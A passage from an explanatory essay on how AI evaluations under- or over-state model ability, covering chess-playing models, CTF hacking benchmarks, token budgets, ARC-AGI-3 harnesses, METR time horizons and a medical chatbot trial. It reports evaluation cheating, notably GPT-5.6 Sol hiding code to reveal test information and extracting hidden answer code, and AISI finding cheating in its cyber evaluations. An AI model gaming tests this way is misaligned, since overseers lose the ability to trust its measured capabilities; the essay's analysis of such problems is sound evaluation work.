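where α sets the strength of the change. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%, counting draws as half a win. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector cut it to 11.9%.

The skill probe had classed 99.4% of a sample of games with random openings as low-skill. So the model seems to have played badly partly because it was predicting the moves of weak players, and changing its estimate of their skill brought out ability it already had. This supports the first explanation of Carlini's result, at least for a small model trained only on chess. The win rate stayed well below 69.6%, so some confusion about the board can't be ruled out. But a full recovery was unlikely anyway, because random openings often leave one side with a winning position before the real game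 starts.

The players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, which is above the model's own level, so the model was probably already playing about as well as it could from the normal starting position. That would explain why the gain from that position was small.

### Image models that learned a concept early

Karvonen studied finished models, but Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed image models through training, which let them see when an ability appeared. They trained the models on simple pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, each paired with numbers for colour and size that served as a prompt. They then prompted the models for a small blue circle, a combination that was not in the training data.

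With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal representation, much as Karvonen did with skill. Separately, they tried prompting for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

The timing suggests that these methods reveal the ability instead of supplying it, because neither worked before about 6,000 training steps and both began to work at about the same point. Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained model that interprets prompts and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With this change, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The later training appears to have mostly taught the model to connect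 prompts to something it could already do.

The researchers found a similar pattern with photographs of celebrities. After two million steps, ordinary prompts still failed to produce a woman wearing a hat, a combination missing from the training data, but changing the model's internal representation did produce one. Most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, such as coloured circles, and they say that real data needs further study. The findings may also not apply to chess, which is a very different task.

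### What OpenAI acknowledged, and how later models play

At least one person at OpenAI knew about the chess ability before users found it. Boris Power, a member of its technical staff, had written on Twitter that the rating was around 1800 and that he didn't think anything had been published. Slatton thought Power meant GPT-4 and believed the claim only after trying the new completion model. OpenAI's description of that model, as Willison quotes it, was "Similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models", which doesn't suggest that it could play chess.

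OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the ability later either. The appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closest, noting that pretraining on chess games makes the untuned models a strong baseline on chess puzzles, but it gives no rating for full games. Judging by its public statements, OpenAI only partly recognised the ability that users had observed.

One user in Slatton's thread pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection about six months earlier. That test was of little use if people ran it on a chat model with an unsuitable prompt. Chess is unusually easy to test, because a program can check whether a move is legal, Stockfish provides opponents of known strength, and many people enjoy trying it with models. An ability without those advantages could easily stay latent for longer.

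More recent models still do not play chess reliably. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), posted in July, includes a summary by the chatbot Claude of results from ChessBench, a benchmark run by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield. According to the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119. These ratings include games that models forfeited by making illegal moves, and they are not directly comparable with Acher's. The summary attributes the poor results to the lack of an adequate internal model of the board. The ratings alone do not establish this, since GPT-4o played much better once it repeated the game before moving.

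## Hacking exercises: scores that rose with better agents and larger budgets

People use capture the flag (CTF) exercises to learn computer security. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in files or a running program, and a player solves the task by submitting it. The format suits tests of AI models because a program can check the answer by comparing two strings. A correct flag is good evidence of ability but not proof, since a model may find it in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

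*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 such tasks taken from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The model receives a task description and some files, runs commands on an isolated computer, reads the output and submits a candidate flag.

### One benchmark in 2024

When the benchmark was new, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. In March 2024, Google DeepMind published an evaluation in which Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%). In September, EnIGMA, an agent with tools designed for such tasks, reached 72%. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95%. That paper, which is also the source of the earlier figures, came from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities.

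Google had already concluded from similar tests that its Gemini model could solve various entry-level challenges but was weak on those that needed longer exploration and planning (*Gemini*, 2023). Turtayev and colleagues argue that earlier studies hadn't brought out everything the models could do.

The four percentages are not quite comparable, because each group chose its own tasks. Palisade left out 15 of the 100 tasks because twelve needed internet resources that no longer worked, two required the model to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched. EnIGMA's score counts all 100. If all 72 tasks EnIGMA solved were among Palisade's 85, its score on those would be 85%, and the gap between the two agents would shrink from 23 points to about 10.

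### Separating the model from the agent

Palisade's experiments allow comparisons with the model held fixed. Every row below uses OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 85 tasks, except that in the last row a second OpenAI model, o1-preview, writes the plan.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent from the benchmark | 1 | 26 |
| Basic agent from the benchmark | Up to 10 | 43 |
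| Palisade's agent | Up to 5 | 79 |
| Palisade's agent, with o1-preview planning | Up to 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o began at about the level DeepMind had found for Gemini 1.0 and ended above 90%, so most of the rise can be explained without a newer model. More attempts account for 17 of the additional tasks. The better agent solved another 36 with only half as many attempts, so it accounts for at least that many. The stronger planner added two.

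The choice of model did affect scores within a given agent. With the basic agent and one attempt at each task, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, o1-preview solved 49, and GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4, solved only 26. In Palisade's agent, replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the total from 81 to 71. That is still far more than o1-preview's 49 with the basic agent, although o1-preview had only one attempt at each task.

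The basic agent allowed only ten commands per task, showed the model only its last five commands and cut each result to 500 characters. Models often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade showed the model its full history, allowed 30 turns, installed software that the model had tried to use, and made it write a short thought before each command, much like the step-by-step prompts of 2022. Palisade's agent also stopped once to make a plan. The basic agent's restrictions may explain why the gains were so much larger than the 8 points that METR's work on harnesses added to GPT-4's score, since METR started from a more usable agent.

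The team removed the changes one at a time from the finished agent to see which mattered. The agent solved 8 fewer tasks without an OpenAI feature that forces the model's output into a fixed format. It solved 4 fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, and 3 fewer without either the plan or the additional software. These losses are small compared with the gap between the two agents, which suggests that the changes can partly make up for one another. The team credits the written thoughts with the largest improvement, but didn't remove them in these tests.

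Memorised answers could also explain the scores, because picoCTF's tasks are public. The team asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two, which the team attributes to the tasks being easy. On another task, the agent used a web address that belonged to a different task in the benchmark, which strongly suggests that some of the material was in its training data. Even if we discount all nine tasks, at least 72 of the 85 remain. But this check wouldn't detect a model that remembered how to solve a task without remembering the flag.

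Palisade also improved its agent by reading records of failed runs on the benchmark itself, so some of the changes may help less on other tasks. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, reduced this problem by dividing 90 of the tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They used one open model throughout, which solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. With less than $36 of computation, they raised this to above 80%, though the higher figure counts success in any of several attempts. In the best method, the model read its failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again, without help from a stronger model or a human expert.

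By mid-2025 the benchmark was largely saturated, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with little change between Google's last two generations of models. Harder exercises leave more room for improvement and reduce the worry that models have memorised the answers. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) covers three live competitions in which GPT-5 solved ten challenges, including two that fewer than 10% of 368 human teams solved. Better agents still help on harder benchmarks. A review of the field, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), finds that they raise scores in every category of task, but least in cryptography problems that call for new mathematics.

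### Larger token budgets

The token budget affects scores more on harder tasks, because they take longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A larger budget had rarely changed earlier models' results, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. That seemed to change with models released from November 2025.

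In June 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same was true in other subjects. In this larger study, the researchers, most of them at AISI, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They added AISI's earlier results from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. For those earlier results, AISI had run ten models on a set of 71 CTF tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and five models on a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million.

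Every model used the same simple harness. When the text of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, so the run could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but to save money, a second model ended the run if it judged three or more answers in a row to be essentially the same.

On the five main benchmarks, each model tried each task five times under each of two conditions:

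- With feedback, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders mark by points, it told the model how many points it had earned.
- Without feedback, the model learned only that the harness had saved its answer, and it could carry on.

The researchers then compared scores at the budget testers typically allow with scores at their own, larger limit. The figures below pool both conditions, and the ± values show the spread across models.

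| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
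| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. By this measure, TerminalBench's gain is close to that of FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues say that both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets, but they raised the TerminalBench budget by only about a third. The typical budgets for the two software benchmarks are also rough, because the researchers had to convert them from limits on time or on the number of turns.

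Gains are larger when the starting token budget is smaller. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, states that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, since many testers already allow several million tokens on those benchmarks.

Models differed widely around these averages, particularly on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where the spread is almost as large as the gain. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks.

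### Success curves and their slope at the cap

A cumulative success curve shows how the share of successful runs grows as models spend more tokens. For a benchmark where answers are right or wrong, let sᵢ be 1 if run i ever produces a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model has used when it first does so. The curve for one run is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

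and the curve for the benchmark, y(t), is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose that three of four runs succeed, after 1, 3 and 20 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve rises to 25% at 1 million, 50% at 3 million and 75% at 20 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would report 50%, with no sign that another success was coming.

One way to check for this is to look at how fast the curve is still rising at the largest budget, called the cap. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

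g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

which gives the rise over the last doubling of the budget as a rate per tenfold increase. If a score climbs from 57% to 60% over the last doubling, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens would then add about 10 points, if the trend continued. They call the remaining growth weak when g is below 1.

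By this measure, all ten models on the CTF tasks and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. The results for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

The threshold is easy to cross on a small benchmark. Five runs on each of 71 CTF tasks make 355 runs per model, so two late successes raise g to almost 2. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model in each condition, one late success raises it to 5.5. The label "still improving" is therefore weak evidence of how much improvement is left. The 8% of tasks that models solved only above 10 million tokens are better evidence for using larger budgets on cyber tasks.

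A flat curve is also hard to interpret. When the model got no feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because it kept giving much the same answer, long before the tokens ran out. A higher token cap would not have changed those runs, but a harness that pushed the model to try new ideas might have changed them.

Another option is to split the same number of tokens among ten separate runs and score them by pass@10. This raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median. So HealthBench's flat curve shows only that longer runs didn't help.

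Other work has found similar limits to longer runs. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked to improve another model through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agent used the additional tokens to refine its initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised scores on Cybench, a harder set of CTF tasks, but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work.

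### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates from software and cyber tasks that a model uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A cap of a few million tokens is therefore enough for short tasks but too low for long ones. The cap doesn't lower the score of an older model that couldn't do the long tasks anyway, but it makes a newer model fail long tasks it could have done with more tokens, so the two models look closer in ability than they are.

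McFadyen and colleagues tested whether fixed budgets understate newer models more by comparing release dates with the steepness of each model's curve once it had begun to solve tasks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve and about 0 if there is no pattern. It was 0.94 for the CTF tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, only 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The claim therefore has good support for cyber tasks, some for mathematics and command-line work, and very little elsewhere. Apart from the one for CTF tasks, each correlation is based on just six models.

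Newer models' greater efficiency works in the opposite direction. On the 27 CTF tasks that every model could solve, the fitted trend implies that the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, so a fixed budget goes further for newer models. On the CTF tasks, newer models could also solve a wider range of problems and were more consistent, which evidently outweighed the effect of their efficiency.

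The budget can also change estimates of how quickly AI is advancing. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

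### Does feedback inflate the scores?

Telling a model whether its answer is right gives it help that many users couldn't provide. If the gains came mostly from this, the study would show that models can keep guessing until someone says stop, which is much less interesting. The runs without feedback allow a direct check:

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback (points) |
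|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.9 ± 10.1 | 11.4 ± 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.5 ± 12.3 | 8.3 ± 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| HealthBench | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

The objection is largely right about Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly half of the gain disappeared without feedback. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options, but feedback that an answer is wrong still helps a model find the right one. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference. Models can test their mathematics by running code, which may already provide much of the information that feedback would.

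The scoring without feedback was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A user would normally see only one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers say their findings on longer runs and repeated attempts stayed the same under these rules, so the stricter scoring mainly lowers the curves.

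AISI collected its CTF results only with feedback, so there is no such comparison for those tasks. The missing comparison matters less here than it would in other subjects because, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues point out, someone who breaks into a real system usually knows at once that it has worked, so telling a model that it has the right flag isn't unrealistic.

Unlimited attempts are less realistic, because a real system may lock an account or alert its owner after a few failures, while an exercise starts afresh each time. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues therefore recommend separate estimates for targets that an attacker can copy and practise on and for targets that allow only one try. For one-try targets, a score that counts any success in ten attempts overstates the danger.

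### What a larger budget costs

A run of up to 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,500 per model, which a government institute or a large developer can afford. But AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

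Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester makes 100 attempts at each of three budgets:

| Cost per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 1 | $20 |
| $2 | 20 | $10 |
| $10 | 25 | $40 |

The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, so a criminal who wanted to save money might choose it. A tester who stopped there would miss the tasks that a model solves only at the highest budget, which are likely to include the most worrying ones. Cost per success is therefore a better guide to what an attack would cost than to what a model can do.

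For the second question, AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and checks whether the models stop solving new tasks as the budget grows. It is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

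## ARC-AGI-3 and time horizons: one model, several scores

A larger token budget helps little if a model loses what it learned earlier in the run, and how much it retains depends on the harness. This made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning. The player gets no instructions and has to try things out, infer the rules and the goal from changes on a grid, and plan a way to win.

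Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level of each game, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve all the games, but a typical person doesn't necessarily score 100%, partly because the baseline for each level excludes anyone who didn't finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

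On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two harnesses. It tested the model on the benchmark's unpublished Semi-Private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
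| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best score in each harness. They come from different effort settings, but that doesn't explain the gap. With both harnesses at the same setting, the gap is smallest at max effort, where it is still about 36 points. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

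### What the harnesses keep between moves

Each move is a new request to the model, which receives only what the harness includes in that request. In the Standard harness, Astra could write notes to carry forward to later moves. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning from earlier moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grew long, this harness used compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

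OpenAI had looked into the official harness in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves with brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

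Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that a switch turns a wall by 90 degrees, and plans to press it three times. If it keeps that reasoning, the next two moves need almost no thought. If it has only a list of its moves, it must first work out why it pressed the switch, and may get this wrong. This would explain why better memory both raises scores and saves tokens. In games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times faster.

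OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A harness that removes that reasoning puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, much as the chat format seems to have done when models played chess.

Retained reasoning may not be the whole explanation. With effort set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness and only 35.2% in the Standard harness. Compaction may account for much of that gap, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives scores with only retained reasoning or only compaction switched on. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

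### Whether the test is saturated

OpenAI announced at launch that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. This is true in the Provider Adapter harness, but a better model could still gain 37 points in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare developers, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer, OpenAI, designed for it. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so this figure is closer to what its customers get.

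Identical conditions may not be fair, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down, and that is a reasonable standard for generality. But 62.7% clearly understates what Astra can do, because the same model scored much higher with a better memory.

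ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW's title therefore overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's memory settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, admittedly on the public games, so a good harness isn't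 enough for a near-perfect score.

In the Provider Adapter harness at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

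### How METR computes a time horizon

METR reports a model's ability in hours instead of percentages. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working, which is typically several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks, runs the model six times on each of the real ones, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

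P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

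The curve also assumes that a task that takes humans ten times as long is always harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's usual chart shows the two steps as equal.

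Estimates become unreliable when a model solves most of the long tasks, because too few failures remain to show where its ability ends. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

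### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

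| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. If the cheating attempts count as failures, they pull the curve down. If they count as successes, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours. If they are discarded, several of the most informative long tasks have no data, so the interval's upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

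Each rule rests on a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have taken an easier route. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills it didn't show in that run. Discarding it assumes that the honest attempts are typical of the rest. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, though it shows some skill at finding weaknesses in a test. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore best read as a cautious estimate that may be too low.

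METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

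METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Another evaluator could give the same model the same tasks with a sterner warning, see less cheating, and measure a different time horizon under the same scoring rule.

### Longer tasks and tasks without a clear answer

METR published its next large update on public models on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for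 judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't easily check the answers to such tasks, which also makes it harder to train models on them. A time horizon for coding is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose what to research next.

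Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Evaluators will probably have to estimate more of these times, which makes the horizons depend more on who does the estimating.

Even in programming, a result can pass a test without being useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

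### What evaluators need to report

Two evaluators who report 62.7% and 98.6% for Astra at max effort can both be right if they used different harnesses. To make their scores comparable, they need to state the model version, the effort setting and exactly what the harness keeps between requests. They also need to name the set of tasks, since Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official results and 13.3% on the public games alone. They need to report the token budget too, because it matters, as the hacking exercises showed, and say how many runs or settings they picked the best score from.

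Reports of a time horizon should also include the version of the task suite, the confidence interval, and the score under each reasonable treatment of cheating. Fithian also recommends publishing diagnostic plots so that readers can check how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for the models.

To compare time horizons, people also have to agree on whose time they are measuring. METR's human testers are new to each task, and METR says its times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and argues that METR's chart is badly misleading about real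 work. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's own adjustments, and both horizons come from messier tasks than METR's. They are good evidence against applying METR's hours-long horizons directly to a company's work, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

Evaluators can most reliably settle whether they saw the same ability by repeating each other's tests. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, but nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness carries forward. METR publishes its analysis code and data but keeps some tasks private, so outsiders can recalculate its horizons more easily than they can repeat its tests.

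## Medical advice and laboratory work: what users get from a capable model

A benchmark gives the model a complete, clearly written task and scores its answer directly, whereas ordinary users have to work out what to tell the model and which parts of its reply to believe. Researchers have run several medical trials that show how much of a model's ability users get in practice.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study of such advice with members of the public, published in Nature Medicine in February. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Participants read about a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history, then had to say what the condition might be and whether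 to treat it at home, see a GP, go to an emergency department or call an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, with no participant involved. These figures come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a report on a German technology news site:

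| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a chatbot | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the next step, and they did worse at naming the condition. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, calls the latter difference statistically meaningful in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Several news reports said simply that the chatbot users did no better than the control group.

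### Where the right diagnosis went missing

During the chats, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of cases, according to heise. That is 22 to 30 percentage points lower than when they had the full scenario. The share fell by at least 30 more points in users' answers, because users often left out a condition the model had named.

A rough calculation suggests that users' failure to adopt correct suggestions lowered their accuracy more than the details they left out of their messages. Suppose that users were right only when the model had mentioned the condition, and that the models did so in 70% of chats. Users then adopted a correct suggestion about half the time, since 34.5/70 ≈ 0.49. If they had all typed in the full scenario but adopted suggestions at the same rate, they would have reached 0.949 × 0.49, or about 47%, which is no better than the control group. If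 they had sent the same messages but adopted every correct suggestion, they would have reached 70%. This estimate is crude, because a model with fuller information might also give a clearer answer that users would accept more readily.

Bean and colleagues found that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, so users had some reason to hesitate. As with pass@k, a model that lists several conditions counts as right if at least one is relevant, but the user has to know which one.

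Users also left things out. One reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, when the answer was gallstones. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives this example along with one about two users who had the same scenario, bleeding on the brain:

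- One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room.
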